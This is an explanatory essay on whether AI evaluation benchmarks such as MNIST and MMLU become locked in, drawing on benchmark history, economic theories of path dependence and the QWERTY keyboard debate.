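# Lock-in in AI benchmarks and evaluation: whether it happens and how fields get out of it

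## What a benchmark is and what it would mean to be locked into one

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) combines a task, a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule so that researchers can compare systems. Benchmark scores are the field's main measure of progress, and they guide decisions about which systems to deploy. Many benchmarks stay in use long after the best systems have come close to the top score, or after researchers have found faults in them. Economists call it lock-in when people keep a standard because others adopted it earlier, even though all of them might do better with another. AI benchmarks may be locked in this way, or the old ones may be good enough to keep.

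### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset with separate training and test portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by their scores. Its example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The problem is to name the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small greyscale image. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that a system labels correctly.

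The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how MNIST was made and used. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. MNIST's creators collected handwriting from US Census Bureau employees and high school students, and mixed the two groups before dividing the images into training and test sets. Yann LeCun, one of the creators, kept an informal leaderboard on his personal website. In February 1999 it listed error rates of 12% for a simple linear classifier, 5% for a method that copies the label of the most similar training images, and 0.7% for the best neural network.

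The division into training and test data is what gives the scores their meaning. Developers may do anything they like with the training images, but their system then has to label images it has not met before. For a system *f* and *n* test items, each an input *x* with a correct answer *y*, the test error is the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where, for accuracy, ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. This average estimates the error to expect on fresh items from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka name three conditions that together make it a good estimate: the test items are independent of the system, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of *n*. On 10,000 images, a system with a true error rate of 1% will typically score within about 0.1 percentage points of it.

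### How shared tests became the norm

In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, built a scanner and used it to record 1,800 letters and digits from 50 writers. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, report that when the two tested another group's method on these characters, it reached 19.6% accuracy, compared with the 78.4% its inventors had reported. Other laboratories wanted the data, so Highleyman offered to mail copies to anyone who would cover the cost. He called the collection an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard", and thought a formal one should be better planned. Hardt and Recht estimate that fewer than twenty copies may ever have existed. Highleyman had left the field by 1963, and few people remembered the dataset when shared tests came back in the 1980s.

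They came back because of a funding problem. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the researcher who led IBM's work on speech recognition, traces the problem to John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs. Pierce chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop paying for machine translation research, and in 1969 he published a letter that did even more damage to speech recognition. He complained in it that researchers built elaborate systems and learned nothing firm from them, so the work was "an experience, not an experiment". Jelinek's group got round this objection by comparing algorithms on stable training and test sets with an automatic metric. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a speech programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, adopted the idea and extended the competition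 from algorithms to research groups.

*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) gives the rules for an early round of the DARPA tests. The round used two sets of 100 recorded sentences, one for systems meant to understand any speaker and one for systems adapted to a particular speaker. The organisers had planned 1,200 sentences per set but cut the number because processing took so long. Two contractors, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN, received the recordings in the last week of February. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word and added none. The rules banned tuning a system on the test sentences but allowed exceptions for research comparisons. Even in this early round, Pallett conceded that such extensive use "constitutes training on test material" and would limit the sentences' future value.

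Many researchers disliked the regime at first, and Liberman recalls complaints that it felt like a return to kindergarten. But it had large advantages. Newcomers got a well-defined problem and the data to work on it, and research groups came to share goals and assumptions. DARPA could also show steady, gradual improvement, which justified decades of funding before any product had succeeded. People who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour, according to the speech and language researcher Kenneth Church, whom Hardt and Recht quote.

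Earlier practice was very different. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered "patient money" from DARPA, which came without required deliverables, and demonstrations that were judged by how much they astonished the audience. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), reviewers in computational linguistics gave high grades to papers from their own school of thought and low grades to papers from rival schools. Papers in that field rarely had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but usually had one a decade later.

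Two features of this history matter for lock-in. First, DARPA set the norm of shared tests, rather than researchers adopting them one by one as they waited to see what others would do. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that DARPA had both the authority and the resources to do this. Second, the norm later held without the funder's backing. Liberman observes that speech and language researchers came to apply the method even where nobody required it.

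### Saturation, stagnation and other faults

The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, or about 13 mistakes in 10,000 images. If another system makes 18 mistakes, the difference is small enough to be chance. A benchmark in this state is saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point where the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. The definition does not include human performance, since systems can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

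A benchmark has stagnated when the top systems tie well below the ceiling. If the five best systems all score close to 40%, they may share a weakness, the test may be too small or too noisy to separate them, or some of its items may be faulty. Abandoning a stagnated test may be premature, because a new kind of system can break the tie and make the test useful again. In practice, stagnation is hard to distinguish from saturation because nobody knows exactly where the ceiling lies. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of the ceiling. Their index rates 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated, but it rises whenever the top scores are close together, whether those scores are high or low.

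Saturation can also be good news, because near-perfect scores on a test that measures the intended ability mean that systems have mastered the task. It is a problem when scores converge because the test is too easy or too narrow to show the real differences that remain between systems.

Two other faults can undermine a score at any level. The first is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data, which breaks the condition that the system has not been exposed to the test before. Evaluators of models trained on web text cannot know what the training data contained, according to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The second is a lack of construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A high MNIST score, for instance, is good evidence that a system can read isolated digits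 but much weaker evidence that it can read a handwritten letter.

These faults can occur separately. A saturated test may still be valid, and a test with poor construct validity may separate systems clearly but rank them on the wrong thing. Whether to leave a benchmark therefore depends on what is wrong with it and what its users want from it.

### Why a test persists

Datasets tend to become benchmarks informally. In the usual course that Orr and Kang describe, a team picks a dataset, perhaps only because it is convenient, and reports a good result. If others cite the work widely, later teams that want to claim the state of the art (the best score so far) have to use the same data. Even a new dataset that fixes the old one's flaws often only supplements it.

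Users stay with the old test in such a case for comparability, the value a score has because others have reported scores on the same test. This creates a network effect, in which each additional user makes the test more useful to everyone else. A researcher with a new method, for example, may have to choose between a familiar test and a better one that few people use. A score on the better test means little to readers until rival systems have scores on it too. The researcher can run those systems, if they are available and the budget allows, or wait for other groups to do it.

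A test can persist for different reasons. It may still be good, in that it ranks systems correctly or serves some other purpose well. Switching may be hard, because it takes money and labour to build a replacement and rerun old systems on it. Or each user may be waiting for the others, because all would gain by switching together but none would gain by switching alone. Only this last case is lock-in in the strict sense, and economists have built formal models of it. A laboratory that keeps an old test because replacing it would take more money and labour than the new one is worth is not locked in in this sense, and its decision may well be right.

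Counting papers cannot show which of these explanations is right, but each leads us to expect something different. If the old test is good enough, a new set of items built in the same way should rank the systems in much the same order. If switching takes too much money or work, free data and ready-made software should draw users away one at a time. If users are waiting for each other, free tools should have less effect, and a rule that moves everyone together, such as a funder's requirement, should have a large one. More than one explanation will often apply, since the work of re-running rival systems on a new test arises because everyone used the old one.

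Continued use of a benchmark is weak evidence of lock-in, as MNIST shows. Two decades after its release, MNIST had more than 30,000 citations, and according to Hardt and Recht researchers were still actively using it, though the field widely considered it too easy. Its website recommended it to people who wanted to try methods on real data with minimal preparation. Someone who only wants to check that new code runs doesn't need a harder test and isn't locked in. That reason for using MNIST doesn't apply to a paper that claims superiority based on a few MNIST images.

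Abandonment of a benchmark is just as hard to interpret. MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, was for years a prominent test for language models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no MMLU score, while Indian models had some of their strongest results on that test. Several leading models had already passed 90%, so saturation is the natural explanation for the omission. But the same assessment warns that developers may also drop a test to save money or to make a model look better.

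### Test sets, metrics and the practice of ranking

People who describe a field as locked in often don't say exactly what it is locked into. It could be a particular test set, such as MNIST's 10,000 images, or a metric that researchers can apply to many test sets. It could also be the whole practice of judging research by rank on a benchmark.

Test sets are the easiest part of a benchmark to study. Researchers can replace one without changing the task, the metric or the leaderboard format, and they can track who uses a given set and when those users stop. They can also check whether an old set still ranks systems properly by writing new items and running the old systems on them. For MNIST, much of the material already existed. The original test set was as large as the training set, but 50,000 of its images had dropped out of standard use. Researchers later recovered these "lost digits" and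 used them as a fresh test.

Metrics can stay in use longer than the test sets on which people first used them. Speech researchers still count wrong words, whatever recordings they use, and translation researchers long scored each new collection of texts with BLEU, a formula that measures the overlap between a system's output and human translations. To find out whether a metric has stayed in use too long, one has to compare its scores with a better measure, usually human judgement, and then see whether researchers act on the result. The choice of metric seems to be partly a matter of convention. As Church and Hestness explain, a leaderboard needs a single number, so researchers must combine two kinds of error, misses and false alarms, into one score. Specialists in speaker identification prefer one formula for this, and specialists in document search prefer another. The difference may partly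 reflect different needs, but shared habit is plausibly part of the reason.

The practice of ranking is the hardest of the three to assess. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, contrast it with the slower judgement that other sciences exercise through peer review, theory and citation, and argue that ranking helped narrow AI research to a single approach. The evidence has to come mainly from history and interviews, because there is no AI field without benchmarks to compare against. Quick turnover of tests doesn't count against lock-in at this level, since a field that replaces its test sets every year may be as attached to ranking as ever. In the words of the Max Planck Institute essay, "Benchmarks come and go, but their centrality hasn't changed." The practice lapsed once, in the 1970s, but its only users then were the handful of laboratories that owned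 a copy of Highleyman's punch cards.

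## Economic models of lock-in and the objections to them

Economists developed the theory of lock-in in the 1980s, with machines and engineering standards in mind. Brian Arthur and Paul David did much of the early work. Mathematical arguments about path dependence still start from that work, according to *Path dependence in an evolving system* (Brenner and zu Jeddeloh, 2024). An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present conditions. A path-dependent outcome is locked in if users also cannot easily leave it.

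### Arthur's model of two competing techniques

Arthur modeled people who choose, one after another, between two techniques that both become more useful as they spread. He set out the first version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and the standard version in 1989. Each person keeps an old machine until it wears out, then has to pick technique A or B and stay with it. The payoff depends on how many people have already adopted that technique, and later adoptions don't change it. Nobody owns either technique, so nobody can cut its price to attract users. Half of the people initially prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

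The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence* (2008), gives the payoffs from the 1989 version, some of which are below.

| Number who already use the technique | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who favour A: payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| People who favour A: payoff from B | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| People who favour B: payoff from A | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
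| People who favour B: payoff from B | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |

A person's natural preference is worth 2 points, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. The lead that cancels out the preference is therefore

natural preference ÷ gain per earlier adopter = 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 adopters.

With 80 users of A and 50 of B, for example, someone who favours B gets 16 from A (8 + 80 × 0.1) and 15 from B (10 + 50 × 0.1). Once A is more than 20 users ahead, everybody chooses it, and each new choice increases the lead. If each existing user added 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lead of just over 10 would be enough.

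Until one technique gets that far ahead, each adoption is equally likely to raise or lower its lead by one. The contest ends when either technique leads by 21. By the standard random-walk formulas, this takes 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions on average, and a technique that is 10 ahead has a 31/42 chance of winning, or about 74%. Early luck is therefore a large advantage, but the other technique can still overcome it. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can be sure that one technique will take the whole market, but cannot tell which.

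Arthur's lock-in result depends on a technique becoming more valuable as more people use it. If popularity makes a technique less attractive, for instance by raising the price of its materials, people switch to whichever technique is behind and the market splits evenly. Arthur also found that both techniques can survive if the gains from wider use level off. This matters for benchmarks because a test with 500 published results may be hardly more useful for comparison than one with 50. If the gains do not level off, a small subsidy to the losing technique has no effect after lock-in, because the gap in payoffs keeps growing. A subsidy large enough to close the gap may drive out the dominant technique instead.

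Neither outcome of this contest is worse overall, because A and B are symmetric and half of the people will miss out on their favourite whichever wins. Arthur used a different set of payoffs, the same for everyone, to show that a market can settle on the worse technique.

| Number who already use the technique | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
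| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person chooses A because it pays 10 and B pays 4. Each adoption raises A's payoff slightly, so everyone who follows chooses A too, even though B would pay a new adopter more than A if each had over 30 users. If the payoffs rise in a straight line between the columns, 100 adopters of A collect 1,495 points in total, compared with 1,885 for 100 adopters of B. However, the early adopters of B would have received less than they did from A, and B's total exceeds A's only when there are more than 61 adopters.

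In this second case, A wins in whatever order people arrive, so the outcome is wasteful but not accidental. With the mirror-image techniques, the winner is accidental but nothing is wasted. Stories about lock-in usually don't separate accident from waste, but someone who says that chance trapped a field in a bad standard needs evidence both that the outcome was accidental and that it was wasteful.

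### What keeps users from leaving

The people in Arthur's model choose only once, but researchers choose benchmarks again for every paper, so a theory of benchmark lock-in has to explain why they don't switch. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) used the standard typewriter keyboard to illustrate three conditions that keep users from switching.

David's first condition for lock-in is technical interrelatedness, which means that the parts of a system have to fit together. A keyboard, for example, is worth more to an office if typists already know its layout. The second is economies of scale across the system, so that each user's costs fall as more people join. The third is that investment is hard to reverse. A typist's training, for instance, is of little use on a different layout.

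Benchmarks seem to meet all three conditions, though to different degrees. A test set has to fit the scoring software, the published results and the expectations of reviewers. Its value for comparison grows with each paper that uses it. Published scores do not carry over to a new test, so researchers have to re-run the old systems on it. This is impossible if the developers kept those systems private and have since withdrawn them.

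David also noticed that typewriters were getting cheaper for their makers to change, while typists were getting more expensive to retrain, so the makers adapted the machines to the typists. By the same reasoning, researchers should be more willing to change their tests when re-running old systems gets cheaper. A standard may also win only because people expect it to.

These conditions explain why anyone who leaves on their own is worse off, but not why people who would all be better off elsewhere don't leave together. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether firms can get stuck with an inferior standard when a better one is available. They found that this can't happen if all the firms want the same thing and know it. The last firm to decide will switch if all the others have. The firm before it can foresee this and will switch too, and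 so on back to the first, which can safely switch because the rest will follow.

When firms are unsure whether the others want to switch to a new standard, each may be willing to join a switch that is under way but unwilling to start one, because it could end up alone on the new standard. The whole group then stays on the old standard even though every firm would like to switch. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia and considered how far firms could overcome it by talking to each other.

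Researchers can easily criticize a benchmark in print. If most of a field has publicly called a benchmark bad, ignorance of each other's opinions cannot be the main reason researchers still use it. They may still not know who will switch first, or to which replacement.

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) models a gradual change from an old standard that already has many users. The first people to switch face most of the incompatibility, so going first is a disadvantage even when everyone knows that the others will follow. A group may also make the opposite mistake and abandon an old standard too quickly, because people who switch take no account of the users they leave behind. Farrell and Saloner call this excess momentum. For benchmarks, it would mean dropping a test that still works and losing the ability to compare new systems with years of earlier work.

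### Liebowitz and Margolis on harmless and harmful path dependence

The best-known critics of this theory are the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. They accept that early choices have lasting effects but doubt that markets often stay with a standard that people could profitably replace. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence, which differ in how much went wrong.

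In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm. For example, a field might keep using one of two equally good collections of handwritten digits because it happened to be published first.

In second-degree path dependence, a choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when the choice was made. A field might adopt a test and discover ten years later that systems can pass it by using a trick. People may regret the choice, but Liebowitz and Margolis do not call it inefficient, because it was the best one available given what people knew then.

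Third-degree path dependence is the harmful kind. It is a remediable error in which people stay with a worse option even though somebody knew, or could have found out, that another was better, and some feasible arrangement would have secured it. This test is hard to meet because the cost of the arrangement counts. If getting every user to agree would cost more than the better standard is worth, staying is the right decision.

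Liebowitz and Margolis argue that remediable errors should be rare because people can foresee which technique will be better. They illustrate this with Arthur's example of unequal techniques. If everyone's payoff depends on how many people eventually use a technique, as it does with a standard, then people who know the payoffs and expect more than 30 users can see that B will be better. They can all choose B, and none will have a reason to deviate.

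This argument is weaker than it looks. Everyone choosing B is a stable outcome, but so is everyone choosing A, since a lone user of B would get about 4 points. People who know the payoffs still can't tell which outcome to expect unless they have some way to coordinate or they decide in the orderly sequence that Farrell and Saloner described.

The argument about ownership answers part of this objection. Liebowitz and Margolis use land as an example. Firms gain from being near one another, so none wants to be first in an empty district. A landowner who expects the district to fill can offer the first firms low rents and recover the money from later arrivals. The owner of a patented technique can likewise cut the price early, and if B will create more value than A, B's owner can afford the bigger discount. Anyone who knows that people are using the wrong standard could profit by coordinating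 the move to a better one. A harmful outcome can last only if somebody knows about the better option and fails to exploit it, and users consider only their next payoff. Liebowitz and Margolis think these conditions are very restrictive, and in 1995 they knew of no convincing case that met them.

Benchmark test sets are usually free, so a maker cannot charge later users to pay the early ones. Makers are usually rewarded with reputation, which comes from citations and gives them some reason to promote a better test. They can offer something like the landowner's low rent by running existing systems on the new test and publishing the scores, so the first outside user has results to compare with. A funder has stronger means, as DARPA had in speech recognition. Whether ownership prevents bad outcomes in AI evaluation therefore depends on whether anyone in a field has both the means and the motive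 to get the others to switch.

### The replies of David and Puffert

David (2000), *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replies that a system is locked in when it has reached a stable state that it will not leave without an outside shock, such as an invention or a change in regulation. That state may be the best possible, as good as any other, or one that everybody would rather have avoided. The harmful kind of lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis describe instead requires people to know that they would all gain by moving, even after paying every cost of organising the move. David objects that rational people in that position would already have moved, so the category is nearly empty by definition.

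If critics of lock-in theory count every obstacle to switching as a good reason not to switch, then whatever persists must have been worth keeping, and no evidence could show otherwise. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, calls this reasoning circular because it assumes that markets would correct any failure in order to show that they have not failed. But Liebowitz and Margolis are right that imagining a better outcome is not enough to show that people made a mistake. Someone who says that a field should have changed its benchmark should be able to say who could have arranged the change and what it would have required.

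The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Liebowitz and Margolis expect anyone who alleges a market failure to name a feasible remedy whose benefits exceed its costs. David answers that economic theory gives no reason to presume an efficient outcome where there are network effects, so those who believe the outcome is efficient should have to prove it. Proof is easier with benchmarks than with keyboards, because researchers can often check an old test against new items, while comparing keyboards fairly requires retraining typists.

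David's other main point is that an early choice should be judged by adding up the costs along the whole path, not only by asking whether switching would pay today. People who cannot replace a standard usually patch it. Each patch may be sensible given their situation, but the money spent on it would not have been necessary if the early choice had been different. For a test set, the sum would include the hours researchers spent correcting wrong answers and checking for leaked items, and any work misdirected because of misleading scores.

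Puffert replies mainly that the cases that interest economic historians typically involve people who could not have foreseen the outcome. David similarly describes the early decision-makers as acting sensibly but with narrow aims, without thinking about the larger system that others would build around their work. The same is true of a team that reports a result on a convenient dataset with no thought of setting a standard.

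Many supposed errors are second-degree cases because they resulted from poor foresight, and Liebowitz and Margolis would not call them inefficient. Puffert objects that remediability is a useful test for a government deciding whether to intervene, but much less useful for explaining why an inferior standard exists or how much it costs. His example is the small coal wagons that British railways used until the mid-twentieth century. According to research he cites, replacing them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But the railways would have saved little until a large share of the wagons had been replaced. Many of the wagons also belonged to the collieries, and regulations protected the collieries' rights. Larger wagons came only after the government had nationalised both industries.

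Nobody has worked out whether changing the regulations earlier would have been worth the cost, so the coal wagons may or may not have been a remediable error. But they do show that the difficulty of coordinating a switch depends on who owns what and who has the authority to decide, and that it can fall sharply when those arrangements change. Independent laboratories may find a benchmark not worth replacing because the switch is too hard to coordinate, even though a single funder or conference could organise it easily with one rule.

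### A worked example for benchmarks

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that an author's benefit from using a test is

benefit = power to discriminate + 0.05 × number of earlier papers that used the test.

The power to discriminate scores how well the test separates better systems from worse ones, and the rest of the formula measures comparability. Only the latest 100 papers count, because researchers stop comparing their work with older systems. The old test has the full 100 papers, which are worth 5 points. A new test scores 8 for power to discriminate but has no earlier papers.

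An author who moves alone gets 8 points from the new test. If everyone moves, the new test will eventually have 100 papers of its own and give each author 8 + 5 = 13 points. The outcome depends on how much power the old test has left.

| Power of the old test | Benefit from the old test | Benefit from moving alone | Benefit once everyone has moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 14 | 8 | 13 | The old test is better |
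| 6 | 11 | 8 | 13 | Lock-in |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 13 | Lock-in |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 13 | Authors leave one by one |

Once the old test's power falls below 8, authors would benefit in the long run from switching to the new test together, but an author who switches alone benefits only once it falls below 3. Between these values the field is locked in. Authors will keep using the worse test for five years if better systems reduce its power by one point a year, or for five months if they reduce it by one point a month.

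Authors lose some comparability even if they all move to the new test together. The first author to use it gives up 5 points of comparability, the next gives up 4.95, and so on, for a total of 252.5 points over the first 100 papers. If the old test still has a power of 6, each paper gains 2 points from the sharper test, and the field comes out ahead at the 127th paper. The first 60 authors are worse off than if nobody had moved, which is the uneven burden that Farrell and Saloner described. If the old test's power is 7.5, the field needs 505 papers to break even. By then the new test may have worn out too, so staying would be the better decision.

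The new test's developers can help by running existing systems on it. Suppose the old test's power is 5, so it gives 10 points, and each published result counts as much as a paper. With 20 results, the new test gives 9 points and nobody moves. With 41, it gives 10.05, so the next author adopts it, which makes it slightly more attractive to the one after. As Arthur found with subsidies, help has no effect until it passes a threshold, and slightly more than that is enough to move the whole field.

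Now suppose people want to replace a metric whose power stays at 5. Better systems do not bring the metric closer to retirement, because researchers can carry it over to a harder test set, as they did with BLEU. An author gets 10 points from staying and 8 from leaving every year, so nobody ever leaves without outside help.

The model predicts that researchers will eventually abandon saturated test sets one researcher at a time, though later than they should, but will keep a flawed metric until something makes them switch together. This difference depends on whether the fault gets worse over time. A test set that measures the wrong ability may still distinguish between systems for years, in which case the model predicts that it will last as long as a flawed metric. A metric can also become less able to distinguish between systems if they come to differ mainly in ways it does not measure.

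Arthur's model and the example probably make lock-in look stronger than it is, because adopters in both must choose between A and B, while a real paper can report several tests. A researcher who has the resources to run both may add the new test without giving up the old one, so the new test builds up results and no one loses comparability. Lock-in should therefore be weaker among the tests that papers report than for the single score on which authors base a claim to the state of the art.

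### Four questions to ask of the evidence

The dispute between the economists leaves four questions for any benchmark that seems to have outstayed its usefulness.

By David's criteria, a claim that early events decided which test won needs evidence that more than one stable outcome was possible and that people did not deliberately choose among them with the later consequences in mind. A test that won because it was clearly better than its rivals did not win by historical accident, whatever faults it has now.

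Network effects can lock in a test only if it becomes more valuable as more researchers use it. If researchers would choose the same test even if nobody else used it, its popularity is not why they use it. Signs of a network effect would be researchers reporting a test they consider poor because reviewers expect it, or a better test spreading only after its makers publish scores for well-known systems. If the benefit of wider use levels off after a few dozen results, old and new tests could coexist.

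The people who chose a test cannot be blamed for a fault that nobody had discovered. Even after the fault is discovered, a better alternative is known only if a replacement exists and there is evidence that it ranks systems more correctly than the old test does.

Judging whether a field should have switched benchmarks means weighing the work of re-running old systems and the loss of comparisons against the continuing work of patching the old test and the harm from acting on its errors. It also means identifying someone who could have organised the switch. The best evidence is a case in which a funder, a conference or a group of laboratories did move a field to a new benchmark, because then we know what the switch required.

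## The famous historical cases, their critics and laboratory tests

Economists have argued about lock-in mostly through a few historical cases, most often QWERTY, the standard English keyboard layout.

### The case for and against QWERTY

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, developed the QWERTY layout in the early 1870s while trying to stop his typewriter from jamming. The arms maker Remington began producing the machine in 1873, but it sold badly. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, so a rival layout could still have overtaken QWERTY.

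Rivals soon appeared. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer didn't need QWERTY because they had no typebars, the metal arms whose collisions had caused the jams. The home row of their "Ideal" keyboard had ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of such machines began to offer QWERTY as an option. David attributes this to touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s and which teachers taught on Remington's layout from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the layout that offices had, so a small early lead could grow into a standard.

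David also argued that the industry had settled on the wrong layout. In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a keyboard that was meant to be faster and less tiring. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that typists who switched to it repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work. If that were true, almost every office in the world would have lost money for decades by not switching.

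Liebowitz and Margolis concluded in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. Their article in Reason magazine, *Typing Errors* (1996), retells the case for general readers and describes their search for the Navy report. Neither the Navy's library nor the Library of Congress could produce it, but Liebowitz and Margolis eventually got a copy from Dvorak International. They doubt that the scholars who cited the report had read it.

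The report compares 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard with 18 who had further QWERTY training. It does not explain how the Navy chose either group. The Dvorak group started at 32 words a minute, a poor speed for people whose dexterity scores were well above average, so they may have had unusual room to improve. The report also calculates the two groups' progress differently. It compares the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but compares the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests with the average of their last four, which counts some of their early progress as part of their starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and was the Navy's leading time-and-motion expert during the war. A later investigator, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak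 had run the experiment himself.

Other tests found much smaller effects.

| Test | Typists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 retrained on Dvorak, 18 given more training on QWERTY | Dvorak group 75% faster after 83 hours, QWERTY group 28% faster |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | 10 retrained on Dvorak, 10 of similar skill on QWERTY | More than 100 hours to regain the old speed, then slower progress than the QWERTY group |
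| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 retrained on Dvorak | 2.6% faster than before after 104 hours |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Retrained on Dvorak | At most 97.6% of the old speed after 100 hours |
| West, 1998 | 8 QWERTY typists, tested on both keyboards | 4.0% faster on Dvorak |

Strong ran the 1956 test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, and published it as *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956). Liebowitz and Margolis rely on it heavily because it had a proper comparison group. Dvorak's supporters distrust it, and Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports their complaint that Liebowitz and Margolis exposed Dvorak's role in the Navy study but left out relevant facts about Strong. The tests of 1973 and 1978 had no QWERTY group. Experienced typists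 also get faster with extra practice on QWERTY, so practice alone may explain even the 2.6% gain.

All four tests retrained people who already knew QWERTY, so they are much stronger evidence about whether an office should switch than about which layout would have been better to learn first. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, came closer to answering the second question by timing the same eight people on both keyboards as they typed common pairs of letters. Typing pairs differs from typing sentences, but the 4.0% advantage for Dvorak fits other estimates. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6%, while the design researcher Donald Norman puts it at about 10%.

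A typist who becomes 4% faster finishes the same work in 3.8% less time, so it would take about 2,600 hours of typing to recover 100 hours of retraining. That is 65 weeks at 40 hours a week, or seven years at an hour a day. With a 10% advantage, it would take 1,100 hours. Switching might have been worthwhile for a career typist, but this calculation overstates the case for Dvorak because it leaves out what 100 more hours of QWERTY practice would have achieved.

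David argues that employers didn't pay for retraining because typists could take the skill to another employer. This would explain why firms passed up an investment that took a year to recover, but not one that took ten days, because they would have needed to keep each typist for only two weeks.

The federal government was a large enough employer to organise a switch. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that the Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters after its study, but that the Treasury blocked the purchase. By 1954 the government was considering Dvorak for all federal employees. It commissioned Strong's test to help it decide, and dropped the idea when he advised against it. Whatever the faults of his experiment, the lack of anyone able to coordinate a change was not the only reason the federal government kept QWERTY.

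### How QWERTY won, and whether it suited its machine

The dispute about the 1880s and 1890s is harder to settle. Popular histories attribute QWERTY's win to a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, when Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist of the time, beat a man who looked for each key on a rival machine. Liebowitz and Margolis found newspaper reports of many other contests. In New York a few weeks later, McGurrin typed 95.8 words a minute and the runner-up typed 95.2. In early 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout, and a colleague typed 129 blindfolded.

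Puffert objects that David never gave the contest such importance. In David's account, it mainly advertised touch typing, which schools and manuals then taught only for QWERTY. Osborne's colleague shows that people could touch-type on other machines, but not that beginners could easily find lessons. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that manufacturers could have trained typists for their customers, since most offices that bought a typewriter had no typists yet. As Puffert notes, they offer no evidence that manufacturers did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. Nobody seems to have established how much of the early teaching came from manufacturers and how much from independent schools, which would do much to settle the question.

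On the early Remingtons, the typebars hung in a circular basket and swung up to strike the paper, and neighbouring bars tended to jam if a typist struck them in quick succession. According to a common story, Sholes moved frequent pairs of letters apart to prevent this. The economist Neil Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, reports that an alphabetical keyboard would have separated those pairs just as well. The machine had too few other characters to separate all the letters, so some had to be neighbours in the basket. QWERTY's strength was that these neighbours were letters that English rarely puts together, such as V and G.

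Kay tested this by counting risky pairs, meaning letters whose neighbouring typebars would strike in succession, in *A Tale of Two Cities*. QWERTY on an 1896 Remington would have produced 158, or about one in 860 words. An alphabetical layout would have produced 9,649, and Dvorak 5,099, or one in 27 words. For Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, Galbraith and Kay report 146 risky pairs with the 1873 version of QWERTY and 2,358 with Dvorak.

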